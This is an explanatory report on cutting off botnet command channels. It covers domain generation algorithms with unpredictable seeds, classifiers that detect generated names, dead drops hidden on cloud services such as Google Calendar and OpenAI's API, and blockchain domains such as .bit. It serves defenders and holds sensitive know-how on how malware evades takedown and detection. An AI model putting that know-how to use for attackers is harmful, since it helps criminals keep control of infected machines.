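After Conficker, ICANN turned its one-off fee waiver into a standing procedure. A registry for a generic ending such as .com can report a security incident and ask ICANN to suspend a contract term that hinders its response. ICANN first called the procedure the Expedited Registry Security Request and now calls it the Security Response Waiver.

*ICANN85* (2026), by CENTR, the association of European national registries, explains why registries need a waiver to register the generated names themselves. A voluntary framework, which registries wrote with a group representing public-safety agencies, lets them either reserve the names or register them and direct the traffic to a sinkhole. But ICANN's contract requires a registry to register names through an accredited registrar and pay ICANN a fee for each one, which soon becomes expensive when a botnet generates tens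 of thousands. CENTR wants a simpler waiver procedure and changes to the contracts, so that registries are not penalized for helping.

Coordination has changed less since 2009. ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) acknowledges that police still have to contact each registry separately, and that no central body distributes the lists of names. The report describes DGA attacks as rare but high in impact. It recommends starting with non-binding best practices, perhaps with ICANN as a neutral clearinghouse, because this would be quicker than making binding policy. ICANN (2025) found that most respondents in the public comments supported more work on DGAs but disagreed about whether the result should be binding. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a briefing for ICANN's committee of government representatives, lists the lack of a central coordination mechanism among the gaps to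 address.

The binding policy work of 2026 concerns other problems. One process would require a registrar that finds a malicious domain to check the same customer's other domains. A second, due later, would limit new customers' access to bulk registration tools. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports that the first set of proposals is out for comment and that review will begin at ICANN's meeting in Bali. Such rules would probably do more against spam and phishing than against DGAs, whose operators need only a few names and can get them from different registrars. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (June 2026) described the work on DGAs as a separate, faster-moving track.

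Even a binding ICANN rule would apply only to generic top-level domains, such as .com. National registries set their own policies, and all 110 top-level domains that Conficker C used were national.

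## Responding when domain names depend on unpredictable data

A few operators have replaced the date with a seed that nobody knows in advance, such as next week's exchange rates. Analysts can still recover the algorithm from a malware sample, but, as *Open SESAME* (2023) explains, they need both the algorithm and the seed to compute the domain names. Analysts and operators both get the seed when a bank or website publishes it, and then race to register the same names.

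Plohmann uses a scheme he credits to Barabosch and colleagues, which sorts DGAs by whether the names change with time and whether the seed is predictable. In this scheme, a DGA with a predictable seed is "deterministic", which is slightly confusing because an unpredictable seed also gives every bot the same list once the seed's value is published.

| | Predictable seed | Unpredictable seed |
|---|---|---|
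| **Names change with time** | Conficker, Gameover Zeus. Defenders can compute future lists. | Torpig, Bedep. Defenders can compute a list only after someone publishes the seed. |
| **Names stay the same** | Kraken, TinyBanker. Defenders can block one list for good. | Little practical use, since the list is fixed once the figure is out. |

Torpig and Bedep appear to be the only two of Plohmann's 40 families whose names defenders could not compute in advance.

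### Twitter trends and Torpig

Torpig, which stole bank passwords, reached computers through Mebroot, a program that took control of their start-up. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) found in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that three kinds of server in this system used generated domain names: those that infected visitors to hacked websites, those that controlled Mebroot, and those that collected Torpig's stolen data. In January 2009 the names of Torpig's command servers depended only on the date and a numerical parameter, which let the researchers take over the botnet for ten days.

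The Twitter data was used to generate the domain names of the servers that infected new visitors. Biehn (2009), in *Big up to torpig authors*, quotes the researchers' project page describing a new algorithm that combined the date with Twitter search trends to get "one additional seed byte" for the download domain. Hines (2009), in *Sinowal Distribution on the Rise*, reports that SophosLabs found the same technique in scripts on infected websites. Zeltser (2011) writes that the bots consulted Twitter, but the blog post he quotes describes a web page that loads an attack site in a hidden frame. Blocking these names would therefore have prevented new infections but left the existing bots under the operators' control. Plohmann's entry for Torpig presumably refers to this code, since the command channel that the researchers hijacked used predictable domain names.

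Researchers could easily find the seed because the script ran in the visitor's browser, where anyone who opened an infected page could read it. The seed was also weak, because a byte has only 256 possible values and a defender could have listed every candidate for a given date without waiting for Twitter. The trends did not always change much. In May 2009, Lamb (2009) pointed out that "Swine Flu" had been at the top for days.

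The operators revised the script by December. According to *Torpig Domain Generator* (hackerthedude, 2009), the new version used Twitter trends from two or three days earlier. The names changed at least twice a day, but the delay gave defenders at least a day's notice. A researcher called Denis published a tool that computed the current name and the two that the operators would need over the next 24 hours. Twitter could also have interfered by changing or withholding the data.

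### Exchange rates and Bedep

Bedep, which made money from fake ad clicks, was active from late 2014 through 2015 and used an unpredictable seed for its command channel. Dennis Schwarz of the security company Arbor Networks reverse engineered the algorithm, and Gen Digital's *When Malware Authors Study Algebra* (2026) explains the mathematics that Schwarz had called a "blackbox".

Each infected machine downloaded the European Central Bank's public file of euro exchange rates and used one Tuesday's rates to compute 50 .com domain names. Until Thursday of each week, it used the previous week's Tuesday rates, and then it switched to the current week's.

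The malware contained tables of prime numbers, each prime *p* paired with a number *q* that divides *p* − 1. The rates selected a pair. Among the remainders left after division by *p*, there is a set of *q* numbers that repeated multiplication cycles through without repeating any. Leaving out the number 1 gives *q* − 1 names. Bedep did this twice, with *q* equal to 23 and then 29:

(23 − 1) + (29 − 1) = 50 names

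Every machine infected with Bedep got the same 50 names but tried them in its own random order. Torpig's bots had all tried their weekly .com name first, so whoever registered that name received most of the traffic. No single Bedep name attracted traffic in this way, so defenders had to cover the whole list.

### From publication to registration

Gen Digital's example uses the rates for Tuesday 7 April 2015. The table tracks the 50 domain names computed from them. The time of the switch on Thursday is approximate.

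| Date | Situation | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Nobody knows the rates | Defenders and the registry can agree who will compute and check the list |
| Tuesday 7 April | The bank publishes the rates, and both sides can compute the names | The .com registry can reserve the names, or defenders can register them |
| Wednesday 8 April | Bots are still trying the previous week's names | Resolver operators can load the new names into their blocklists. If the operator has bought one, its registrar can suspend it |
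| Thursday 9 April | Bots switch to the new names | Resolver operators can block the lookups, and network owners can see which machines make them |
| Until Thursday 16 April | The names remain in use | A registrar or registry can still suspend the operator's name, but he can buy another that nobody has blocked |

Defenders thus had about two days before the bots started using a list, and could still do some good for another week. Speed was a bigger obstacle than money. Registering all 50 names would have cost $250 to $500 a week, at the 2009 prices of $5 to $10 a name given by Stone-Gross and colleagues. But a registrar that took two business days to handle a complaint, as in ICANN's worked example, would have used up all the time before the bots switched to the new list. A court order with a fixed list of names would have been out of date within a week, so a plaintiff would have needed permission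 to keep adding names, as Google got in the BadBox case. Resolver operators could act fastest because they needed nobody's permission, but they could protect only their own users.

Gen Digital says that the operator registered names two to five days before using them. Two days fits the gap between Tuesday and Thursday, but five is possible only if he left some names idle after the bots had switched. Either way, a defender who acted on the Tuesday had a good chance of registering the names before the operator. Arbor ran a sinkhole for three days and received connections from about 82,000 addresses, which suggests that defenders could do this in practice.

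Every bot had to download the bank's file, which gave network owners another clue. But a detection rule that looked for this download fired constantly on people checking exchange rates. A download followed by a burst of failed lookups for long .com names would have been much better evidence.

### A Bitcoin balance and Orchard

Orchard installed other malware on its victims' computers, most recently a program that mines cryptocurrency. 360 Netlab's *A new botnet Orchard Generates DGA Domains with Bitcoin Transaction Information*, published in August 2022, traces three versions back to early 2021. All three computed domain names from the date. The third also generated a second list of names, using as its seed the balance record of a Bitcoin account that reputedly belongs to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor. People send small sums to this account at unpredictable times.

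360 Netlab found the seed by analysing a sample, which contained the address of a public web page that shows the balance. Another team independently reached the same result.

Defenders had no fixed amount of time to act, because any payment into the Bitcoin account changed the seed and made the current names obsolete. The record that 360 Netlab reproduced showed 3,393 transactions, an average of about one every day and a half since Bitcoin started in January 2009, though 360 Netlab describes the payments as daily. The irregular changes were also a problem for the operator, since a name he had just bought could become useless within the hour. Anyone can pay into the account, so a defender could in principle have changed the seed on purpose, but 360 Netlab mentions no attempt to do so.

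Orchard also had routes other than the Bitcoin list. Each version contained a fixed name under DuckDNS, a service that lets customers point a name at a changing address. DuckDNS could have removed that name, and defenders could have blocked the date-based names in advance. Even then, the operator could have reached his bots through the Bitcoin list, which had just 16 names at a time.

### Finding bots from failed lookups

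A resolver operator can find infected machines without knowing the seed or even the algorithm. Most of a bot's lookups fail because the names are unregistered, and the operator can see these failures even when the seed is unpredictable.

*From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (2012), by Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, describes a system called Pleiades that collects failed domain lookups and groups names that have a similar make-up and are requested by the same machines. Bots with the same domain generation algorithm (DGA) fail on similar names, so their lookups tend to fall into one group. Pleiades then compares each group with models of known DGAs and creates a new model if none fits. In traffic from large North American internet providers, it found twelve DGAs, six of them new and six variants of known ones. A follow-up article, *Detecting and Tracking the Rise of DGA-Based Malware* (2012),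 adds that Pleiades can often identify the command server as well, which gives the defender a particular name to report to a registrar.

Failed lookups also usually reveal a bot well before it finds a domain name that works, and so before it receives any commands, as Drichel, Meyer and colleagues (2020) note in *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers*. Failed lookups make up only about a tenth of all lookups, so monitoring them takes fewer resources.

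Grouping requires the resolver to keep track of which machine requested what. Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues (2018), in *FANCI*, avoided this by judging each failed name on its own. Their program measures 21 features of a name, such as its length, its share of vowels and digits, and its entropy, which is higher when a name uses many different characters about equally often:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

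Here *p* is the share of the name that each character makes up. A harmless name from a university network scored 3.64 and a generated one 4.05. That gap is too small to identify a malicious name by itself, so FANCI combines the features in a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on whether the name is malicious. The researchers trained it on known generated names and on failed lookups from RWTH Aachen University and Siemens. It recognised DGAs absent from its training data with over 99% accuracy, and it found ten that were missing from Plohmann's archive.

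Newer classifiers use neural networks, which read a name character by character and learn from labelled examples which sequences are suspicious. Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues compared one with FANCI's features on 26 DGAs in *Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets*. The neural network averaged 98.7% accuracy and FANCI's features 93.8%, but the test removed domain endings and subdomains, which left eight of the 21 features unused. The researchers then designed names to defeat those features. FANCI's accuracy fell to 59.9%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the neural network's fell to 85.5%. Drichel and colleagues later found that classifiers trained on real failed lookups recognised such names correctly, so the weakness may lie partly in the training data. These tests date from 2018 to 2020, so they are weak evidence of how well the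 methods work against newer malware.

### What a small error rate means

Many failed lookups have harmless causes. People mistype addresses, and badly configured devices keep requesting names that no longer exist. Schüppen and colleagues also list antivirus programs and Google Chrome, which looked up random names to check whether the network was tampering with its lookups. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, adds DNS tunnels, which carry data inside lookups and produce names much like those of a DGA.

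Suppose that a large network has ten million failed lookups a day and that bots make 10,000 of them. A classifier catches 99% of the bots' lookups and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

correct alarms = 99% of 10,000 = 9,900

false alarms = 1% of 9,990,000 = 99,900

Only 9% of the alarms are correct. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless lookups, it would raise 9,990 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be correct. A network owner who cut off a machine after one alarm would still be wrong about half the time.

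Counting alarms per machine is safer. If a bot makes 50 failed lookups a day, the classifier flags almost all of them. A harmless machine with as many failed lookups averages one false alarm every two days at the 1% rate. The owner could therefore investigate only machines with ten or more alarms a day and miss few active bots. This works less well when the errors are related, for example when a misconfigured printer requests the same odd name all day. FANCI handles some of these cases by exempting popular domains and names that are common on the local network.

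### Names made of words

DGAs that join dictionary words, such as Matsnu's, are harder to detect because their names have normal proportions of vowels and consonants. *Dictionary Extraction and Detection* explains that traditional detectors rely on generated names having odd mixtures of letters. Spooren and colleagues cite earlier work in which random forests did badly on word-based names and neural networks did better, possibly because they memorise the words that a DGA uses. A method that analysed how the words link up across many names did better still.

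*Real-Time Detection of Dictionary DGA Network Traffic using Deep Learning* (2020) describes Bilbo, a classifier that combines two types of neural network. In four hours of traffic at a large company, it found at least five potential command networks that commercial tools had not flagged. Legitimate businesses also combine ordinary words in their domain names, so an analyst still has to check each case before blocking anything.

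Grouping failed lookups by machine helps with these names too. A dozen failed lookups of two-word names from one computer within a minute are suspicious, even if each name looks harmless.

### Why unpredictable seeds stayed rare

An unpredictable seed stops defenders from registering the domains in advance, but few operators have used one. Operators have not explained why, so the reasons can only be inferred.

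Most operators were probably under little pressure to try it, since Plohmann's registration figures suggest that few families ever faced a complete block.

Operators who did face one had easier ways to respond. Making malware generate more names takes only a small change to its code, whereas Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that buying all of Conficker's daily names at market prices would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. The registries blocked those names instead. An operator can also release a new version with a different fixed seed. *Open SESAME* notes that this takes the operator very little work, while analysts typically have to reverse-engineer the new version by hand.

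An unpredictable seed also burdens the operator. He can't buy names months ahead either, so he has to register new ones on time every week, or every day, for as long as he wants to keep his bots. Torpig's operators failed to register many of their command names in advance even when the names were predictable. The operator also depends on websites he doesn't control. Bedep got the time from one website and exchange rates from another, and if either had closed or changed its format, the bots could have been unable to compute the names.

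This last drawback probably mattered a lot, because an operator whose bots already read a public website can more simply post his server's address on such a site. The bots then don't need to compute any domain names.

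## Removing orders hidden on social media and cloud services

Malware that uses a dead drop looks up its orders or its server's address on a public page. Suppose the page is on Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish plain text. An infected machine downloads the page, decodes a line of it into a network address and connects to the server there. If a hosting company shuts that server down, the operator edits the page to direct infected machines to a new one.

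Registrars and registries can do little about orders hidden on Pastebin, because the only domain name the operator depends on belongs to Pastebin. But the company that runs the site can delete the page or close the operator's account under its terms of service, without a court order.

### Pointers and complete channels

Many dead drops hold only the address of a server. Deleting the dead drop stops bots from finding a new server, but bots that already know the current one can keep using it, so defenders have to act against the server too. If the hosting company shuts down the server before the dead drop is deleted, the operator can edit the page to point bots to a new server.

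Other malware communicates entirely through the service. The operator writes orders into a calendar or spreadsheet, and the malware writes stolen data back into it. There is no separate server for a hosting company to shut down, and closing the account stops both the orders and the transfer of stolen data. The provider may also have a record of everything the two sides sent, although it is usually encrypted.

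### Why operators choose ordinary services

A connection to Google or Dropbox looks like thousands of others that an office makes every day. It is also encrypted, so the network owner can usually see which service a machine contacted but not which document. Patrick Whitsell, a Google researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Chinese APT41 Exploits Google Calendar* (2025), says attackers use cloud services "to blend in with legitimate activity". Blocking the whole service would stop the malware, but an internet provider that blocked Google Drive would cut off every customer who keeps files there. A company can block a service more easily if its staff don't use it.

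The security company Recorded Future found that at least 25% of more than 400 malware families had abused legitimate web services over two years, according to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*. For *Hiding in Plain Sight*, presented in 2023, Yao, Fuller and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 malicious Windows programs from each of the years 2020, 2021 and 2022 on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning. The number that communicated only with web services rose from 53 to 173.

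Much of that increase comes from malware that only downloads a program or uploads files. Samples that used a web service as a dead drop, to find another server, rose from 5 to 33 in a thousand, but most malware in the study still relied on the operator's own servers.

### Cases from 2009 to 2026

In August 2009 Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks noticed a Twitter account that published only strings of random-looking letters. The strings decoded into shortened links, which bots followed to download more malware. Twitter soon suspended the account, but the operator had another on Jaiku, a similar service.

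Hammertoss, which FireEye described in 2015 and linked to a suspected Russian state group, computed a new Twitter account name every day. A post on the account led to an image containing hidden orders, and the malware uploaded stolen files to cloud storage. The operators registered only some of the names, so on many days there was no account for Twitter to remove. But once someone had recovered the algorithm, Twitter could have reserved the names in advance, as registries do with domains that malware generates. In *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation* (2025), Fuller, Yao and colleagues found that the fugrafa malware family also computes account names, and they suggest the same remedy.

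The security company ESET reported in 2017 that Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group, had hidden a server's address in a comment under a photo on Britney Spears's Instagram account. A malicious Firefox extension searched the comments for one that passed a numerical check, then assembled a shortened link from its letters. Instagram could delete the comment, and the link-shortening company could disable the link. ESET found that the link received only 17 visits in the month of the comment, which suggests a trial run, so removing the link would have achieved little.

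APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, ran a two-way command channel through Google Calendar. Google discovered it in late October 2024, after the group had used a hacked government website to spread malware called ToughProgress to other government bodies. According to The Record's *China-linked hackers exploit Google Calendar in cyberattacks on governments*, the malware created an event dated 30 May 2023 and put encrypted stolen data in its description. The operators put encrypted orders in events they added for certain dates in July. The malware checked the calendar, carried out the orders and wrote the results into new events.

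Google deleted the calendar and shut down the related projects on Workspace, its office software, according to CyberMaterial's *APT41 Uses Google Calendar For C2 Operations*. Larsen, who writes as a member of the Google team in *APT41 Uses Google Calendar for Command and Control*, adds that the team updated Safe Browsing, the list that browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites. None of these reports gives a date for the deletion, so they show only that it happened within the seven months between discovery and disclosure.

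Google both investigated this case and ran the service involved, so it did not have to persuade another company to act. It still could not keep the group off its services permanently. CyberMaterial notes that APT41 had already used Google Drive and Google Sheets as a command channel in April 2023, against a Taiwanese media organisation. The group also used other companies' services. IMDA's *APT41 Recent Activities*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, says APT41 had distributed malware through free web hosting since August 2024.

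Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware controlled through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building assistants on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's investigators found the malware in July 2025 while responding to a break-in, several months after the intruders had entered the network. The malware never used the models, only the API's message storage. The operator left encrypted orders as messages in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them, ran them and posted back encrypted results. It identified itself to OpenAI with a built-in API key, a code that works like a password.

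Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the key and the account. This should have cut off every copy of the malware containing that key, since the operator couldn't send a new key without another way into the machines. The intruders may have had one, because SesameOp was one of several files that could have carried messages in and out of the network. Microsoft doesn't say when OpenAI acted or whether the intruders lost their access. It does give network owners a search that lists which programs on their machines contact OpenAI, so they can look for programs that have no reason to do so.

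In February 2026 Google reported a similar channel in Google Sheets. A suspected Chinese group, which Google calls UNC2814, passed orders to its malware through spreadsheet cells. Google confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries. It closed the group's cloud projects and accounts, and said it expected the group to try to rebuild.

### How providers respond to outside reports

In the Calendar and Sheets cases, Google acted on its own findings. Yao and colleagues tested what happens when outsiders report abuse. They examined 10,000 malware samples, including 7,000 that the security company Netskope already suspected and had supplied. They confirmed that 893 samples from 97 families abused 29 web services. About half of the 893 still had working content online. They reported 129 items, mostly files and posts, to 15 providers, which had removed 65 (50%) by the time the study was published.

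That average conceals a large gap between providers. These are the five that received at least ten reports:

| Provider | Items reported | Items removed | Average response in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Drive) | 42 | 11 | 138 |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 |
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Apart from Google Drive and GitHub, providers took down 53 of 60 items, all within two weeks. Blogspot, which Google also owns, removed its four reported pages in an average of five days, so the delay at Google Drive was probably due more to that product's procedures than to company policy. The researchers could not submit their evidence through Google's reporting form.

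The share of items removed is a poor guide to how much malware lost its channel. Google Drive, one of the slowest providers, hosted content for 214 of the 430 samples that still had something online. But about a quarter of the samples (110) depended on a single record at Afraid, a free service similar to DuckDNS, and Afraid removed that record in two days.

Removals continued after the study. Georgia Tech (2023), where most of the researchers work, reported in a September news release that 79.8% of the items had been removed, which would be 103 of the 129.

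Much of the delay came before anyone complained. On average, malware that used an item first appeared on VirusTotal 253 days after the item was created. Operators may leave a file or account idle before using it, so this figure doesn't measure how long victims went unprotected. But it does suggest that faster replies from providers would solve only part of the problem.

### From a report to a suspension

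A provider has to confirm the abuse before it deletes anything. Malware often contacts a well-known site only to check that the machine is online, and 32% of the samples Netskope suspected did nothing more. Some malware also downloads legitimate software. One family fetched a popular networking program from GitHub, and deleting the program would have harmed thousands of ordinary users.

Yao and colleagues therefore traced what the malware did with the text or file it received. Their program, Marsea, steers a sample through its branches and supplies substitute data when the real page is gone. It records whether the malware saves the content as a file, runs it as a command or uses it as the address for a new connection. On 20 samples that the researchers had analysed by hand, Marsea correctly identified 40 of 43 uses of a web service. The provider then receives the item, the account behind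 it and an explanation of how the malware uses them.

The account can lead to others. In one case, the researchers started from a single Pastebin post used by malware called Ursu. The post's author had published 46 more, one of which contained a script that read a page belonging to a second account. Pastebin removed 76 further posts from the two accounts. An outsider could follow this trail because Pastebin shows an author's other posts, but half of the services the researchers examined don't. To link accounts, the provider can also compare sign-up details and login addresses, which outsiders never see.

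Evidence has to be copied before the suspension, and sometimes quickly. SesameOp, for example, deleted each order from OpenAI's service after reading it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the government require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while investigators seek a warrant or other order. The provider's access logs are especially useful because they can show which network addresses requested a dead drop, and therefore where the infected machines are. Without those logs, public view counts can give only a crude estimate of the number of victims. Yao and colleagues used them to estimate up to 909,788 victims from 33 items, but nearly all of the total came from Pastebin views, which include repeat visits and automated crawlers.

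Suspending the account is usually better than deleting one post, since the operator could otherwise post again under the same name. The provider should also block reuse of the name, because the operator could register it again and recover his bots, as he could with a lapsed domain.

A suspension is less effective if the malware has somewhere else to look. Fuller and colleagues analysed 100,000 samples from 2012 to 2022 and found 8,906 that used dead drops, 68% of them on Pastebin. Of these, 6,706 did not read blockchain records, and the researchers identified a backup dead drop in only five. Almost every other sample in that group would have been unable to find a new server through a dead drop once its one page was removed.

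More recent operators have planned for removal. Gen Digital's *Inside the JDownloader supply chain attack* describes a bot that finds its servers only through a list of six dead drops. Defenders can read all six locations in the bot's settings, but they have to remove every page before the operator uses a remaining one to send out a new list. The password stealer Lumma kept fallback addresses on Steam and Telegram, and Glassworm, which spreads through extensions for programmers' tools, has used a Google Calendar entry as a backup.

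After suspending an account, the provider needs to watch for replacements. Yao and colleagues found four malware families that had moved, two to new accounts on the same service and two to another company's service. All four changed account names. The two that changed companies each kept its file name, and one of them moved from GitHub to Discord within four months. A provider that shared the names and contents of the files it removed could help the next company recognise them.

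### Scanning for pages nobody has reported

A provider can also search its own service for dead drops. Operators disguise the addresses they post, so a search for known malicious addresses would miss most dead drops. In Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, example.com becomes ZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=. Some operators apply two or three such steps, so trying every combination on every post would take too long.

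Fuller and colleagues avoid the guesswork by extracting the decoding steps from the malware, which has to contain them. Their program, VADER, analyzes how a sample turns a downloaded page into a server address and records the steps as a recipe. The provider applies the recipe to its posts, picks out anything that then looks like an address and checks it against lists of malicious servers. The recipe still works when an operator posts a new address in the same encoding, even though the posted text is different. Seven recipes were enough for all 8,906 samples.

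One sample that used Pastebin led the researchers to 13 more dead drops there, even though they could only download posts at random. They also applied the recipes to recorded network traffic and found 67 server addresses hidden in 72 dead drops on 11 services. Providers removed 68 of these 72 dead drops (94.4%).

The researchers report the other four as false alarms, because they count an item as malicious only if the provider took it down. This makes the accuracy figure hard to interpret, since a provider that wrongly ignored a real dead drop would lower VADER's measured accuracy, and one that deleted a harmless page would raise it. Eight of the dead drops existed before their server appeared on any list, so a scan on the day they were created would have missed them.

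The method works best against criminals who reuse simple encodings. None of the dead drops that Fuller and colleagues discovered used strong encryption, but SesameOp's messages on OpenAI's service did. The pages in the JDownloader attack also held encrypted addresses. A provider might find the decryption key in a copy of the malware, but without a copy it would see only meaningless characters, which are common in legitimate files too.

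Privacy also limits scanning. Fuller and colleagues point out that Discord already scans the files it hosts and that Google scans for images of child sexual abuse. But a server address is not illegal in itself, and searching private calendars or spreadsheets for one would mean decoding everyone's. Scanning public posts raises fewer privacy concerns. The Stored Communications Act also restricts when a provider may share the contents of private messages with outsiders, so researchers may have to supply the recipe and let the provider run it.

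### Relying on one company

A willing provider can act faster than a court. Pastebin answered reports in a day and Discord in two, while the BadBox court order gave registries three business days from the judge's signature to move a domain. The provider also needs no help from registries in other countries, and the malware's operator gets no notice of a hearing.

The same arrangement leaves defenders with little recourse when the provider is slow. They can sue, but a lawsuit over a single file would cost far more than the operator spends to replace it. One malware family in the study by Yao and colleagues used four GitHub accounts whose repositories were all created on the same day. The researchers suspect that weak checks at registration encourage this. Stricter checks would make it harder for the operator, but would also inconvenience everyone else who opens an account.

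Removing accounts faster risks closing harmless ones, whose owners usually have to appeal to the company that closed the account. Requiring evidence of what the malware does with the content protects these users better than acting on every complaint, and it can take less than 138 days.

All these remedies work only if some company can delete the record. About a quarter of the dead-drop samples that Fuller and colleagues found read their server's address from a public blockchain, where no company can delete it.

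## Cutting off domain names registered on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and keep in agreement. Most blockchains record payments in a cryptocurrency, but a few also record domain names. A malware operator who loses a server can still point such a name at a new one, and no registrar or registry can suspend the name.

### Who controls the record

Namecoin, a modified copy of Bitcoin, began in 2011 and offers names ending in .bit. Emercoin followed in 2013 with .bazar, .lib, .coin and .emc. To register a name, the buyer uses a private key to sign a transaction containing the name and the network address it leads to, then publishes it. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and add the transaction to their copies. After that, only the holder of the key can change the address, and even the company that sold the name has no power over it. Rand,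 Ostman and Cassini, three Namecoin developers, write in *Namecoin Introduction 35C3 Monero Assembly* that censoring a .bit name is about as difficult as freezing bitcoins.

The names are also cheap and anonymous. A .bit name cost about two cents in 2017, and the buyer gave no contact details, according to *.bit* (2017), an article by abuse.ch, a project that tracks malware servers.

Some companies hold their customers' keys and could seize a malware operator's domain name, though a careful operator would keep his own key. Anyone with more than half of the computing power behind a blockchain can also rewrite its past entries. By 2014 one group, F2Pool, consistently had over 60% of Namecoin's computing power. Randall, Hardaker and colleagues suggest in *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders* (2022) that defenders could press such a group to redirect malicious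 names, but they expect this to be difficult and describe no attempt.

The ledger also keeps a public record of every address that a name has ever had. Abuse.ch could see when the operators of Chthonic, malware that steals bank logins, registered one of their .bit names and each time they changed it. *Beating the Blockchain*, a paper for a 2018 security conference, explains how to map operators' servers from these records. Defenders can then block the servers' addresses or report them to the hosting companies.

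### Why bots need a special resolver

Malware still has to look up the name. An ordinary resolver can't find .bit names because .bit isn't on the root servers' list of recognised endings. The malware therefore has to use a special resolver or a web gateway, a server that reads the blockchain for others. Such a server has an ordinary network address and a hosting company, and a court can give orders to its owner. Randall and colleagues argue that this puts defenders in much the same position as with ordinary domains.

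Two researchers quoted in Trend Micro's *Bit Domain Used To Deliver Malware and other Threats* said that an infected machine has to change its DNS settings to reach .bit names, and that an alert administrator will notice the change.

Some internet providers block these names by accident. They redirect all their customers' lookups to their own resolver, even when the machine asked for a different one, so a query for a .bit name goes to the root servers and fails. Randall and colleagues examined such queries at B-root, one of the 13 root servers, for a day in October 2021 and two weeks in April 2022. During the two weeks in April, 66 .bit names received many requests every day, and at least one security product labelled 48 of them malicious. The October sample included names used by the Necurs botnet and by GandCrab, a ransomware family.

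The researchers conclude that malware still relied heavily on Namecoin and Emercoin, but the query counts are better evidence of infected machines that could not reach their operator than of working command channels. A query that ends at a root server has failed, and a bot can keep querying a name long after its operator has given up.

### The dispute at OpenNIC

OpenNIC is a network of volunteers who run public resolvers for people who want names outside ICANN's system. Almost all the .bit malware that abuse.ch saw in the year to September 2017 contained a list of OpenNIC resolvers. Abuse.ch tested 59 of these resolvers and found 52 working, of which eight refused to look up some malicious names. This did little to stop the malware, because a bot that got no answer asked the next resolver on its list. If a bot's list held four of the 52 picked at random, the chance that all four were among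 the eight would be

(8/52) × (7/51) × (6/50) × (5/49) = 0.03%

Abuse.ch advised everyone who did not use OpenNIC to block all of OpenNIC's resolvers. It also noted that one of Chthonic's .bit names was still active almost nine months after registration, longer than any ordinary command domain its author could remember from recent years.

OpenNIC had a policy against censorship. In *botnets mitigation*, a message to the project's mailing list, Holly (2018) says that OpenNIC's top-tier servers were not allowed to block any name and that a volunteer who broke this rule would be replaced. These servers pass the records for each domain ending to the resolvers, whose volunteer operators could decide for themselves whether to block names. OpenNIC's *DNS Blacklisting API* describes an optional list of malicious names from the blocklist organisation Spamhaus, meant to protect the project's reputation.

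Volunteers had a practical reason to use the list, because Spamhaus also blocklisted resolvers that answered for malicious names. In a mailing-list exchange that Taylor (2017) reproduces, one volunteer said his hosting company seemed likely to keep suspending addresses that Spamhaus complained about, but he saw no obligation to block a name just because Spamhaus had asked.

In June 2018, Emercoin's representative, Oleg Khovayko, told OpenNIC that botnets were using the servers through which Emercoin supplied its names. He had found what looked like encrypted commands in one name's text record, and he did not want to serve criminals. He proposed, among other things, that Emercoin's servers answer only OpenNIC's ten top-tier servers. Holly replied that if Emercoin could not provide an uncensored list, OpenNIC would find someone else to do it. Aragon (2018), in *botnets mitigation*, thought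 that Holly had misunderstood and that the restriction was reasonable. The restriction would have kept bots away from Emercoin's servers, but they could still have used OpenNIC's.

In December 2018 an OpenNIC member proposed dropping .bit. The argument for keeping it was that OpenNIC was supposed to be an open platform that looks up names without judging their owners. A volunteer who filters names also has to trust someone else's list. The argument for dropping it, set out in the proposal OpenNIC published, was that nobody could contact the owner of a .bit name, so the penalties fell on the volunteers. Their domains had been blocklisted, their email had been blocked and their hosting companies had threatened to shut them down, all without any warning from the security companies. The proposal also warned that police might hold OpenNIC responsible if someone distributed child abuse material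 through .bit, though its author knew of no such case.

The author called OpenNIC "directly responsible for the creation of a whole new class of malware". That is an exaggeration, because operators had used .bit since 2013 and there were other ways to look the names up. But OpenNIC was the largest such service, according to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, which reports that OpenNIC's members voted 13 to 2 on 25 June 2019 to drop .bit.

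Namecoin's *OpenNIC does the right thing* (2019) welcomed OpenNIC's decision to close its .bit service. OpenNIC generated all its .bit answers on one central server, so its users had to trust that server and lost the protection against tampering Namecoin was built to provide. They could still look up .bit names by running Namecoin's software themselves. Supporters of uncensored names therefore had reasons to want the service closed, as did opponents of malware.

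Randall and colleagues attribute the change to indirect pressure from Spamhaus, Malwarebytes and others, whose blocklists had made .bit too troublesome to support. No court ordered it. Randall and colleagues don't say how many bots the decision cut off. OpenNIC continued to look up Emercoin's names.

### BazarLoader and other gateways

BazarLoader, malware that installs other malware, used a domain generation algorithm (DGA) to compute domain names under Emercoin's .bazar ending. Over two weeks in April 2022, Randall and colleagues saw about 39,000 .bazar names that machines requested on most or all days, nearly all apparently generated by BazarLoader.

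Low prices help defenders as well as the operator. At three cents a name, buying all 39,000 would cost about $1,200. Randall and colleagues encountered a transaction fee of nearly $80 for a name on Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, and at that rate the same number of names would cost over $3 million. They suggest that defenders could register the cheap names before the operator does, as defenders already do with .com names, but they report no case of anyone doing so.

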